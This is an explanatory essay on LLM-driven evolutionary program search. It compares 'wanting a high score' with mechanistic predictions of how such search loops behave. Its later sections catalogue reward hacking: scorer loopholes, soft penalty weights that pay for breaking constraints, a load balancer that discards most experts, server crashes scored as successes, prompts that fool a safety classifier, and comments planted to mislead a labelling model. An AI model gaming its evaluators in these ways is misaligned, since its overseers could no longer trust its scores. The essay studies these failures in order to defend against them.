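# Does It Help to Say That a Language-Model Evolutionary Search "Wants" a High Score?

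## What is a proposer–scorer search loop, and what are the two ways of predicting it?

A language-model evolutionary search is an automatic method for finding good computer programs. A language model, the *proposer*, writes or edits a program, called a *candidate*. A fixed piece of code, the *scorer*, runs the candidate and returns a number. The stored candidates form the *archive*, and high-scoring ones go back to the proposer as material for further attempts. This cycle, the *search loop*, often repeats thousands of times.

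People who watch these loops often say that they "want" a high score. This is a figure of speech, but it is also a way to predict what a loop will do, by assuming it has a goal and expecting whatever would serve that goal. In a *mechanistic account*, the predictions come from the loop's parts: how likely the proposer is to write one program rather than another, what the scorer's code checks, and which candidates the selection rule keeps.

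The current systems descend from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind project described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). FunSearch paired a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator inside an evolutionary procedure. It evolved a single Python function of ten to twenty lines and drew millions of samples from small models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor of the same name, which edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Google has used AlphaEvolve on data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and open problems in mathematics. Open-source versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, followed within months.

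### The problem of the 26 circles

A standard test for these systems, still used in papers from October 2026, is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If circle *i* has radius *rᵢ* and centre (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), a packing is legal when it meets two conditions. For every pair of circles, *rᵢ* + *rⱼ* must not exceed the distance between their centres. For each circle, *rᵢ* must not exceed the distance from its centre to the nearest side, which is the smallest of *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, 1 − *xᵢ* and 1 − *yᵢ*.

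Working by hand, one can fit twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid for a score of 2.5, then add a small circle in one of the gaps to reach about 2.541. The best value that people had found before 2025 was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve 2.63598, according to figures collected in *ThetaEvolve* (2025). Such small improvements don't require a language model. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, a team using a conventional optimisation solver beat its results on several benchmarks, including circle packing, as the Berlin institute ZIB reported.

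Most of the difficulty is in placing the centres. Once they are fixed, both conditions are linear in the radii, so linear programming, a standard method, finds the best radii directly. *ExpEvolve* (2026) uses a version of the task in which the candidate supplies only the 26 centres and a linear program computes the radii.

### One cycle

**Drawing a parent.** Each cycle begins with a parent, a program from the archive that the proposer will be asked to improve. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) draws the parent at random, from an archive of 40 programs in the circle task. A program's chance of selection is proportional to the product of two numbers. The first is 1/(1 + e^(−10(*F* − *m*))), where *F* is the program's score and *m* is the median score, so better programs get more weight. The second is 1/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of offspring the program already has, so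 heavily used programs get less weight.

Suppose the median is 2.50. A program that scores 2.60 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15. A program that scores 2.50 and has no offspring gets 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, so it is more than three times as likely to become the parent. Anyone who assumes that the loop always builds on its best program will often mispredict the next step.

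**Building the prompt.** The loop's controlling code then assembles a prompt for the language model from the parent program, the parent's score, a few other programs from the archive and some instructions. Some prompts include much more than others. ShinkaEvolve's default circle-packing prompt, reprinted in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), gives the record of 2.635 and a list of expert hints. One hint is that the best arrangement probably mixes circles of different sizes, and another recommends SLSQP, a standard routine for constrained optimisation in the SciPy library. One system that *ExpEvolve* uses for comparison sends only the task instruction and three programs drawn at random from the archive.

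**Receiving an edit.** The language model returns a change to the parent program. In AlphaEvolve this is usually a list of replacements, each giving a passage of the old code and the new code to replace it. Lange and colleagues ask for such an edit 45 per cent of the time, a complete rewrite another 45 per cent, and a combination of the parent with a second program the remaining 10 per cent.

**Running the scorer.** The scorer executes the new candidate, tests the resulting packing against the two conditions and returns the sum of the radii. The candidate is usually itself a search program rather than a plain list of coordinates. The example printed in *EvoAlloc* (2026) starts from five different layouts and improves each by simulated annealing, which makes random moves and accepts bad ones less and less often. It then refines the result, computes the radii by linear programming and returns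 the best of the five packings. According to *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), this helps because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a search program that tries millions of constructions within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds.

**Storing or discarding.** If the selection rule admits the candidate, the loop adds it and its score to the archive. Otherwise, the loop discards it. Once a fixed-size archive is full, adding a program requires removing another. The next cycle begins with another draw.

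### What stays fixed during a run

In the standard arrangement, the scorer, the selection rule and the language model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same throughout the search. The model therefore retains nothing from one call to the next. The archive changes, and so do the prompts that draw on it, so the loop carries information forward only as stored text and scores. If candidates in cycle 140 are better than those in cycle 3, it is because the model was given a better parent to edit, not because it got better at geometry.

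Some systems loosen this arrangement. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions in its prompts alongside the programs. ShinkaEvolve has a language model summarise recent results every ten generations and adds the resulting advice to later prompts. It also uses several language models and calls more often on those whose recent edits improved on their parent programs, so the mix of proposers changes although each model stays the same. A larger departure, which Novikov and colleagues mention among related work, is to keep training the language model by reinforcement learning during the search. Anyone predicting that kind of loop has to track changes in the proposer's behaviour as well as in the archive.

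### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle for a chess computer, but it is hopeless in practice. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as when the computer doesn't respond because it is unplugged.

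An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon. The prediction fails if the clock malfunctions, and predicting what the clock does when full of liquid helium requires physics.

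From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, the observer predicts that the chess computer will not take the knight because it can see that it would then lose a rook. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict any other way. The method seldom identifies a single move, but it can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. It is also fragile, because it assumes both that the system works as designed and that the design is close to the best possible.

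On this view, the best stance depends on the task. A player facing the computer does well to take the intentional stance, an engineer redesigning it the design stance, and a repairman the physical stance. Dennett did require that ascribing beliefs and desires help us predict something we could not have predicted without them. Suppose we say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

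### Predicting the circle-packing loop

To take the physical stance literally, an observer would have to follow currents through the processors of a data centre, which nobody can do. The mechanistic account is a practical alternative based on code and probabilities. Like the physical stance, it deals with what the parts do, regardless of what their makers intended. (Dennett would count following a program line by line as a detailed form of the design stance, but separating the two is useful here because what a scorer's code does can differ from its purpose.) The observer samples the proposer to see what it tends to write, reads the scorer, and applies the selection formula.

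An observer who takes the design stance predicts the search's behavior from what each part is meant to do. The proposer is meant to produce workable variations, the scorer is meant to reject illegal packings and grade legal ones, and the archive is meant to preserve good programs. If every part works as intended, the best score will climb and then level off, and the final program will produce a legal packing near the record.

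To predict the system from the intentional stance, we ascribe a desire and some beliefs to it. The desire is for the highest number the scorer will give. For the beliefs, Dennett's rule is to ascribe the relevant truths the system has had the chance to learn, which here means roughly what the prompts contain. A rational agent that wanted a large sum of radii and knew some programming would call a good optimiser rather than place circles by hand. It would start the optimiser from many layouts and use all the time available. This is a decent forecast, and it takes a minute to make.

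Theory also gives some support for using the intentional stance here. Dennett argued that the stance should work on unfamiliar creatures if natural selection has shaped them, because selection is a reason to assume they are well designed. An archive is also a product of selection. But Dennett was relying on what evolution achieves over the long run, and Lange and colleagues ran their circle search for only 150 generations.

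A detail of that search shows how the forecasts can separate. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so many scorers forgive very small violations. The scorer in the main ShinkaEvolve run, which came from OpenEvolve, allowed a slack of one millionth. Lange and colleagues found that their winning packing did break the exact rules, and that shrinking every radius by one hundred-millionth was enough to repair it. So no two circles overlapped by more than two hundred-millionths, about a fiftieth of what the scorer would have let through. Inflating all the circles to use up the slack would have added roughly 0.00001 to the score. That is tiny, but it is some fifty times what the existing overlaps had gained. (*ThetaEvolve* puts ShinkaEvolve's slack at a tenth of this figure. Even then most of it went unused.)

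An agent that wanted the highest possible score would have used all of the slack if it knew about it and none if it didn't. Whether the intentional stance fits this result therefore depends on which belief the observer ascribes to the agent, and the observer has to ascribe it before seeing the outcome, because a belief filled in afterwards predicts nothing. On the mechanistic account, numerical optimisers push circles together until they touch, which leaves errors of about this size, and the scorer accepts them. A single run cannot settle much, and a fair comparison would require making predictions from both accounts in advance.

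The design stance is a third competitor in that contest, and it often gives the same forecast as the intentional stance. "It was built to raise the score" and "it wants to raise the score" both predict that the curve will rise and that the loop will favour strong optimisers over elegant code that scores badly. They can even agree about cheating, depending on how the loop's function is described. If its function is to pack circles, a program that fools the scorer is a malfunction that the design stance fails to foresee. But if its function is to raise the score, the same program is the loop working properly, and an observer can predict it without ascribing any wants. A success for "it wants a high score" therefore counts in favour of wanting only where "it was built to raise the score" would have predicted something else. Such cases are most likely to involve beliefs, because a forecast that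 depends on what the loop has had the chance to learn about its scorer goes beyond a statement of what the loop is for.

### The two behaviours to be explained

A search most invites talk of wanting when it uses a *loophole*, a way to get a high score without doing the task that the scorer was meant to measure. A candidate that uses a loophole is an *exploit*. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw this often enough to name it the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was scorers that checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, only at separate points. A function that dips below zero between those points can still pass.

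*Rediscovery*, in which the loop returns something people had already found, is much more common. On a set of more than 50 problems, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the known constructions are probably optimal and so could not be improved on. The methods inside the programs are often familiar too. ShinkaEvolve's winning circle program starts from a spiral layout and combines simulated annealing with SLSQP, a routine recommended in the system's default prompt.

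Both accounts can explain why the loop produces exploits and why it reuses known techniques. If the loop wants a high score, an exploit is an easy way to get one, and a proven technique is a sensible way. On the mechanistic account, an exploit survives because the proposer happened to write it, the scorer passed it and the selection rule kept it. Known techniques turn up because the model's training text and the prompt contain many of them.

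## How can the two accounts be made to give predictions that can be compared?

To compare the two accounts, an observer has to use each one to assign probabilities before the run starts. The simplest outcome to forecast is the program the loop finally returns (*x* below), since most talk of wanting is about what a loop ends up with.

### Three probability models

Let *s*(*x*) be the score that the scorer gives to program *x*. The most direct way to turn "it wants a high score" into probabilities is the *bare intentional model*:

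*p*(*x*) ∝ exp(*b* · *s*(*x*))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". A program's probability is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all programs up to some maximum length. The strength of pursuit is *b*. If *b* is 0, all programs are equally likely. If *b* is 10, a circle-packing program that scores 2.63 is about two and a half times as likely as one that scores 2.54. As *b* grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring programs.

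The reason to use an exponential is that it assumes as little as possible beyond the loop's average score. Of all the distributions with that average, the one with the most entropy has this form. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds a measure of goal-directedness on the same principle.

The bare model leaves out how programs come to be written, which is an obvious defect. Two programs with the same score get the same probability, even if one is a tidy call to SLSQP and the other reaches the same packing through pages of junk code that happens to run. There are vastly more programs of the second kind, so the model assigns them most of the probability. It also leaves out difficulty, so with a large *b* it predicts the best packing that any program could output, whether or not anyone knows how to find it.

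Dennett's intentional stance ascribes beliefs as well as desires, and beliefs repair much of this. The *informed intentional model* is

*p*(*x*) ∝ *q*(*x*) · exp(*b* · *s*(*x*))

Here *q*(*x*) stands for what the system "knows". It is the probability that something with its knowledge and habits would write *x* if the score made no difference. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard result that the formula gives the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty, weighted by 1/*b*, for moving away from *q*. So *b* measures how far the system will depart from its habits to raise its score.

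The *mechanistic model* has no pursuit term. The proposer writes *x* with probability *q*(*x*), the loop draws *n* candidates independently, and selection keeps the one with the highest score. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a single proposal scores no higher than *x*, and *F*⁻(*x*) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner is *x* when all *n* draws score at most *s*(*x*) but they do not all fall below it. If no two programs share a score, this gives

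*p*(*x*) = *F*(*x*)ⁿ − *F*⁻(*x*)ⁿ

This is independent sampling. It leaves out the archive, which in a real loop makes *q* change from cycle to cycle.

### Why the informed model and the mechanistic model nearly coincide

We write *u* for *F*(*x*), which is roughly the share of the proposer's programs that *x* would beat. When each individual program is rare, the mechanistic formula is very close to *q*(*x*) · *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹. Because *u*ⁿ⁻¹ = exp((*n* − 1) · log *u*), the mechanistic model is an informed intentional model in which log *u* is the score and *n* − 1 is the strength of pursuit. For example, modeling the search as a loop that keeps the best of 200 guesses gives the same forecast for every program as modeling it as an agent that pursues a high rank with strength 199, so we can't tell the two apart by looking at the returned program.

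The match is less exact if we assume the agent cares about the raw score instead of rank. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-*n* distribution and the exponential one converge as outputs get longer, provided that *n* is matched to the allowed distance from *q*. The proof assumes a language model that picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) independently of the others, and a reward that adds up token by token. Program scores don't add up this way. One changed line can make a packing illegal, and an exploit can score far above everything else.

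Suppose, for example, that 90 per cent of proposals are crude layouts scoring 2.54, just under 10 per cent are good optimisers scoring 2.63, and one in 10,000 is an exploit scoring 3.00. After 200 draws, selection returns a good optimiser 98 per cent of the time and the exploit 2 per cent of the time. No single value of *b* reproduces these probabilities from raw scores. At *b* = 12, the exploit has the correct probability of 2 per cent, but the crude layouts have 74 per cent. At *b* = 75, the good optimisers outweigh the crude layouts by about 95 to 1, but the exploit outweighs both by about a billion to one.

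Here the accounts really do differ, and somebody could run the test. Selection by best score uses only the order of the scores. If the exploit paid 3,000 instead of 3, the mechanistic forecast would stay at 2 per cent, whereas an agent that cared about points should become much keener to find it. (ShinkaEvolve's formula for drawing parents doesn't quite work by rank, but it levels off for programs well above the median, so an enormous score earns little extra weight there either.)

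A theorem also limits how far selection can move a loop's output from what its proposer would have written without selection. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the programs the loop returns, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection has multiplied each program's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the formula above the factor is *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹, and log *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n* draws, so the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is about 4.3 nats for 200 draws and 8.0 nats for 8,000.

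Many papers had treated log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact KL divergence between best-of-*n* sampling and the original model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and can be a loose one. If a model has just two equally likely outputs and one of them scores higher, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes. A cruder limit is that taking the best of *n* draws multiplies any single program's probability by at most *n*. If the proposer writes a particular program once in a million attempts, that program has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the result of 200 independent attempts.

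Four nats is small compared with the 250 nats of uncertainty in a 500-token program, assuming the proposer's choice of each token carries half a nat on average. Nearly everything an observer would like to know about the returned program is therefore in *q*, which both models contain, and the term for pursuit or selection adds very little.

The comparison is therefore between two ways of estimating *q*, and the time and money each takes. The intentional observer takes a minute to estimate it by asking what a competent programmer who had read the prompt would try. The mechanistic observer samples the proposer and counts how often each program appears. This is more accurate for common programs, but it costs money, and for rare programs it can cost as much as the search itself.

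### A loophole that one proposal in 10,000 finds

Suppose each proposal independently has a 0.0001 chance of being an exploit, and an exploit always outscores honest programs. The loop returns an exploit if at least one of its n proposals is an exploit, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

| Independent proposals | Chance that the loop returns an exploit | Upper bound on the distance from *q* |
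|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 4.3 nats |
| 8,000 | 55% | 8.0 nats |
| 50,000 | 99% | 9.8 nats |

The middle row matches the budget that Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used in *Evolution or Illusion?*, where they gave each search strategy 40 separate runs of 200 iterations on each task, or 8,000 proposals. They treat the outcome as a running maximum, first over the iterations within a run and then over the runs, which is the same as the selection step in the mechanistic model. They found a flaw in one of their scorers only because they launched so many runs.

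"It will exploit the scorer" is right in the limit but usually wrong for short runs. If every proposal has the same nonzero chance of hitting a loophole, one eventually will. In this example, the chance that this has happened passes one half at 6,932 proposals. At 200 proposals, an observer who confidently predicts an exploit will be wrong 98 times in 100, even though the loophole exists and nothing in the loop prevents its use. The bare intentional model does not include *n*, so an observer who weakens *b* for short runs is using the length of the run, rather than that model, to make the prediction.

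The mechanistic observer has a different difficulty, which is finding a basis for the rate of 0.0001. Suppose this observer draws 3,000 programs from the proposer and finds no exploit. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to 1 in 1,000. The forecast chance of at least one exploit is then between 0 and 18 per cent for a run of 200 proposals, and between 0 and almost 100 per cent for a run of 8,000. Reading the scorer's code helps to show whether a loophole exists, but not how often this proposer will find it.

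Feedback from the archive can change the chance of an exploit from one cycle to the next, but the calculation keeps the same form. If the chance of an exploit in cycle *t* is *qₜ*, the chance that a run avoids exploits is the product of (1 − *qₜ*) over all cycles. Suppose that after 50 cycles a harmless-looking program enters the archive, and that 1 per cent of edits to it produce exploits. If every later cycle builds on that program, the chance of an exploit within 200 proposals rises from 2 per cent to 78 per cent. An archive full of legitimate programs could equally lower the chance, because the proposer would have only legitimate code to imitate.

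An experimenter can vary the amount of feedback gradually. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes splitting a budget of *N* generations among *k* fresh starts of ShinkaEvolve, where *k* = 1 is the ordinary archive search and *k* = *N* is independent sampling. The intentional observer can also account for feedback, since a system that reads its own archive has a chance to learn from it, and the ascribed beliefs should change accordingly. Feedback alone is therefore not evidence for either account. The two can be compared by how well each observer predicts the way the proposer's output changes when the archive changes.

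### Rules for a fair comparison

Both observers should write down their forecasts before the run, including any beliefs that the intentional observer ascribes to the loop. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) set a good example in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, although they were studying which search method works best, not whether loops have goals. They committed their predictions before each experiment and published them with the outcomes. For one batch, they predicted that their own method, FlashEvolve, would beat their version of ShinkaEvolve by at least 160 points on a programming-contest scale, and it won by 162. One of their three predictions about a learned rule for stopping early held. They had also agreed to replace an earlier, more flattering figure of 241 in their abstract if the new lead was below 180 points, and they did.

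The two observers also need the same information, including access to the scorer's code, the prompt, the selection rule and any sample of the proposer's output. Otherwise the comparison only shows that people who know about a loophole predict it better than people who don't. If an observer has to call the language model to get information, those calls should be counted the same way for both. Xu and colleagues keep a single count for each problem of every call to the language model, including calls that produce no program. The same method would suit forecasters, because a forecast that requires 50,000 calls to predict a run of 200 is less efficient than doing the run.

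A *log score* works well for grading the forecasts. After each run, an observer receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Observers minimise their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they really hold. The penalty for overconfidence is severe, and it is infinite if an observer gave zero probability to what happened.

Suppose an intentional observer always gives a run a 95 per cent chance of ending in an exploit, while a mechanistic observer knows the true rate of 0.0001 per proposal. Both forecast 100 runs of 200 proposals each, and two runs end in an exploit. The intentional observer's total logarithmic penalty is about 294 nats, and the mechanistic observer's is about 10. If they instead forecast 100 runs of 50,000 proposals each, and 99 end in an exploit, the penalties are 8.1 and 5.7. The penalties differ little on long runs,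 so a fair test needs runs short enough for the outcome to be in doubt.

Judging the accounts by accuracy alone would favour whichever had more adjustable parts, so complexity has to be penalised too. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a standard way to do this. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. Each extra bit adds a one-time penalty of about 0.7 nats, while the penalties for bad forecasts keep accumulating. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival therefore comes out ahead only once its forecasts have beaten the rival's by a total of about 14 nats.

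How to apply the penalty for description length here is open to dispute. "It wants a high score" takes a few words, whereas the proposer's weights are billions of numbers. If the mechanistic observer is penalized for the weights, better predictions won't make up for the penalty over any realistic number of runs. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Described as a mechanism, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. For a search loop, though, that comparison understates the length of the intentional description, because the informed model also needs *q*. A reasonable compromise is to let both observers query the proposer, with the same penalty per call and no penalty for its weights. One could also forbid queries, so that both observers would have to guess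 *q* from general knowledge of what language models write. Allowing queries suits an engineer with access to the system, while forbidding them suits an outsider, and the observer who predicts better may differ between the two cases.

Finally, the observers have to agree on what they are forecasting: *whether* an exploit will appear, *which* one, *when*, or *how often* across repeated runs. An account may predict one of these well and another badly. "It wants a high score" applies most directly to whether an exploit will appear. With a list of known loopholes, it also helps predict which one, since an agent should prefer the loophole that raises the score most. It gives almost no information about when, whereas the mechanistic model gives a full probability distribution over cycles.

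Forecasts of how often a search will succeed are the hardest to check against published work, because developers usually report their best result. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) notes that few developers report how results vary from run to run. It cites FunSearch as one exception, with 4 successes in 140 runs. An observer who had given each of those runs a 95 per cent chance of success would have had a total log loss of more than 400 nats.

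### Existing measures of goal-directedness

Two research groups have already quantified Dennett's idea. MacDermott and colleagues define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They first choose the decisions to explain and a utility function that the system might be pursuing. They then build a family of exponential models like the bare one above, with a different strength of pursuit for each level of competence. Finally, they take the model that best predicts the actual behaviour and subtract the predictive accuracy of a uniform guess from that model's accuracy.

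MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can step left or right, with cheese on one side. If it steps towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model in the family predicts that rate, and its average log probability is −0.50. A coin-flip prediction gets −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The measure also falls when a goal becomes easier to reach. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small simulated grid, even a perfect policy scored lower, because more policies would have done well without aiming at the target. By the same reasoning, a loop that matches an easy record gives little evidence that it is pursuing a high score.

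The uniform baseline is a poor fit for search loops because almost no random string of characters is a working program. A proposer that writes valid Python, with no feedback or selection, would beat the uniform guess by an enormous margin and appear strongly directed at the score, even though its advantage comes from the model's training text. Replacing the uniform baseline with *q* solves this, but a loop of 200 independent draws can then register at most 4.3 nats, the best-of-*n* bound.

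MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness also can't provide evidence for "it wants a high number" over "it wants packings of a certain kind". They prove that if a decision affects a later variable only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable as towards the later. In the circle task, a program affects its score only through the 26 circles it outputs (assuming it can't tamper with the scorer). To tell the two goals apart, someone has to change the scorer and run the loop again. MacDermott and colleagues suggest interventions of this sort for telling true goals from spurious ones, since their measure covers only the conditions under which the system was observed. They also warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text, because any deterministic policy looks perfectly directed at producing its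 own actions.

*Agents and Devices* compares the two accounts directly. It defines a *device* as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as something that acts, with occasional random errors, to achieve a goal. Orseau and colleagues give each category a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to compute which better explains a system's behaviour. They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and coloured balloons. The devices were rules that chose a move based on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of four balloons.

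When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation did better by about 19 nats. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation did better by about 7 nats, or odds of roughly 900 to 1. In another trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with a single fixed goal explained this worse than devices did, with a penalty of 92 nats against 64. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agents' penalty fell to 30, so the agent explanation did better. The result depended on which agents the observer included, which is a strong reason to list them before the run.

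The method fits search loops poorly in three ways. It assumes that errors are random, but a loop's departures from the best possible program reflect the proposer's systematic tendencies. It also requires the observer to work out the best action for each goal, which is easy on a small grid but infeasible in the space of programs. Finally, Orseau and colleagues explicitly leave out the design stance. Comparing only agents and devices would therefore count some successes as evidence for the intentional account when "it was built to raise the score" explains them equally well.

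A third proposal avoids computing best actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures, which a trained classifier estimates. For search loops, the analogue would be a classifier that distinguishes programs returned by selection from programs straight from the proposer. This would detect selection, but the informed intentional model predicts the same difference, so the classifier's success would not favour either account.

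*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The reversal in the balloon experiment supports this claim, as do disagreements over how heavily to penalize complexity. A forecasting contest can still work despite much of this subjectivity, because it ranks two stated sets of forecasts under stated complexity penalties and doesn't require deciding what the system is really like.

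Search loops are also unusually easy to study. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which behaviour alone can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. Two of them are full observability and an observer who can redesign the environment at will. Anyone who runs an open-source loop can largely meet these by logging every candidate and rewriting the scorer. Two further assumptions, that the agent maximises utility perfectly and that it generalises perfectly to new environments, are much harder to grant.

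### Simulating a run as luck plus noise

Engineers already make mechanistic forecasts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The scores were noisy because training the same design from a different random start gives a different error rate. To decide whether to use more computing power to reduce the noise, the team tried simulating a simplified AlphaEvolve run. As they explain in a footnote, they modelled each program as a random process with one distribution for its improvement over the starting program and another for measurement error.

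The simulation replaces *q* with a distribution over scores, which is far easier to estimate. It contains no goals or programs, but it can still predict something useful. The team's main search evaluated about 2,500 designs. If none of them had been any better than the starting point, normally distributed noise would still have made the best measured score about three and a half standard deviations too high, and the curve of best results would have climbed as if the search were making progress.

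Kramár and colleagues believe that something like this happened in their real search. They attribute a large early drop in the measured error to lucky random starts, and the final designs improved less on fresh test data than the curve had indicated. Their remedy was to train each design several times to reduce the variance. An observer who said "it wants a low measured error" could have foreseen that the loop would keep lucky results along with good ones. But to predict how much of the gain would vanish on fresh data, the observer would have needed the size of the noise and the number of draws, which are inputs to the mechanistic model.

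## Does "it wants a high score" predict the exploitation of scorer loopholes?

An observer who says that a search loop wants a high score predicts that the loop will eventually return an exploit if one scores higher than legitimate solutions. The observer also predicts that if engineers close that loophole but another still scores higher than legitimate solutions, a later run will use the other one.

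These forecasts need very little information. Many scorers enforce a constraint by subtracting points, so that the number they return is

Score − *w* · Penalty

where the engineer chooses the weight *w*. Suppose that breaking the constraint adds 10 to Score and 4 to Penalty. The violation then changes the total by 10 − 4*w*, which is positive whenever *w* is below 2.5. At *w* = 2 a program gains 2 points by breaking the constraint, and at *w* = 3 it loses 2. An observer can work this out without seeing a single candidate, and the answer is the same whether the programs pack circles or schedule deliveries.

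The same reasoning can predict how large a violation will be. Suppose that a violation of size *v* adds 10*v* to Score and 4*v*² to Penalty, so small violations add very little penalty. The net gain, 10*v* − 4*wv*², is largest at *v* = 1.25/*w*. Raising the penalty weight *w* from 2.5 to 25 shrinks the best-scoring violation from 0.5 to 0.05, but at any finite weight some violation still produces a net gain. An engineer who thinks of the loop as wanting points would expect this and reject illegal candidates outright.

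In its AlphaEvolve guide, Google Cloud warns that with an objective of this form, the search may find solutions that get a higher total by ignoring the constraint. It recommends increasing the penalty weight substantially. If the problem persists, it suggests adding a sentence to the problem description saying that solutions that break the constraint are invalid regardless of score.

That last piece of advice makes little sense if the loop simply wants points, because the sentence doesn't change any program's score and an agent that cared only about the score would ignore it. On the mechanistic account, the sentence could work because it changes what the proposer tends to write. The informed intentional model can also allow for this, through *q*. Google Cloud gives no figures on whether the sentence helps, but anyone with access to a loop could test this by running the same scorer with and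 without it.

The inequality *w* < 2.5 is a fact about the scorer, and all the accounts can use it. The intentional stance is useful because it leads an observer to check this inequality first, but the observer can't use it to predict whether the proposer will ever write a program that exploits the loophole. With a soft penalty, there is seldom any doubt that it will, since careless programs break constraints all the time, but other loopholes are harder to hit.

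### What the exploits looked like

The simplest exploits take advantage of a requirement that the scorer's author forgot to include. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran open-source search loops on ten problems in computer systems. One problem involved mixture-of-experts models, language models divided into many sub-networks called experts. The candidate program sets how many copies of each expert to make and which graphics processor holds each copy. The scorer rewards an even load across the processors and a short running time. The search achieved a very even load by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. On another task, some candidates got high scores by bypassing a stage of the evaluation.

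In early AlphaEvolve runs by Kramár and colleagues, the metric counted a missing server response as a success, so some runs came to favour inputs that crashed the server. This stopped when the team began counting a missing response as a failure.

Neither exploit requires understanding the scorer. A buggy load balancer can easily lose most of its experts, and a program can crash a server by accident. Once such a program exists, the search keeps it because it scores well. The leaky checks that Georgiev and colleagues blamed for their "cheating phenomenon" are similar, since a function can dip below zero between two test points without anyone aiming for the gap.

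Georgiev and colleagues also traced some of the cheating to unreliable queries to cheap language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems, two of which concern searches that fooled a model acting as judge. In Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search looked for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, and a classifier scored the responses. The archive filled up with prompts that produced safe responses the classifier marked as unsafe. The team replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares responses, which proved harder to fool.

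The other search, ACES, fills an archive with programming puzzles that exercise different combinations of skills. One language model writes a puzzle for a requested set of skills, and another reads the code and labels the skills it needs. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the writing model began to put comments at the top of simple scripts that listed advanced skills as requirements. The labelling model then labelled the scripts with those skills, so the archive appeared to hold a wide range of puzzles. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

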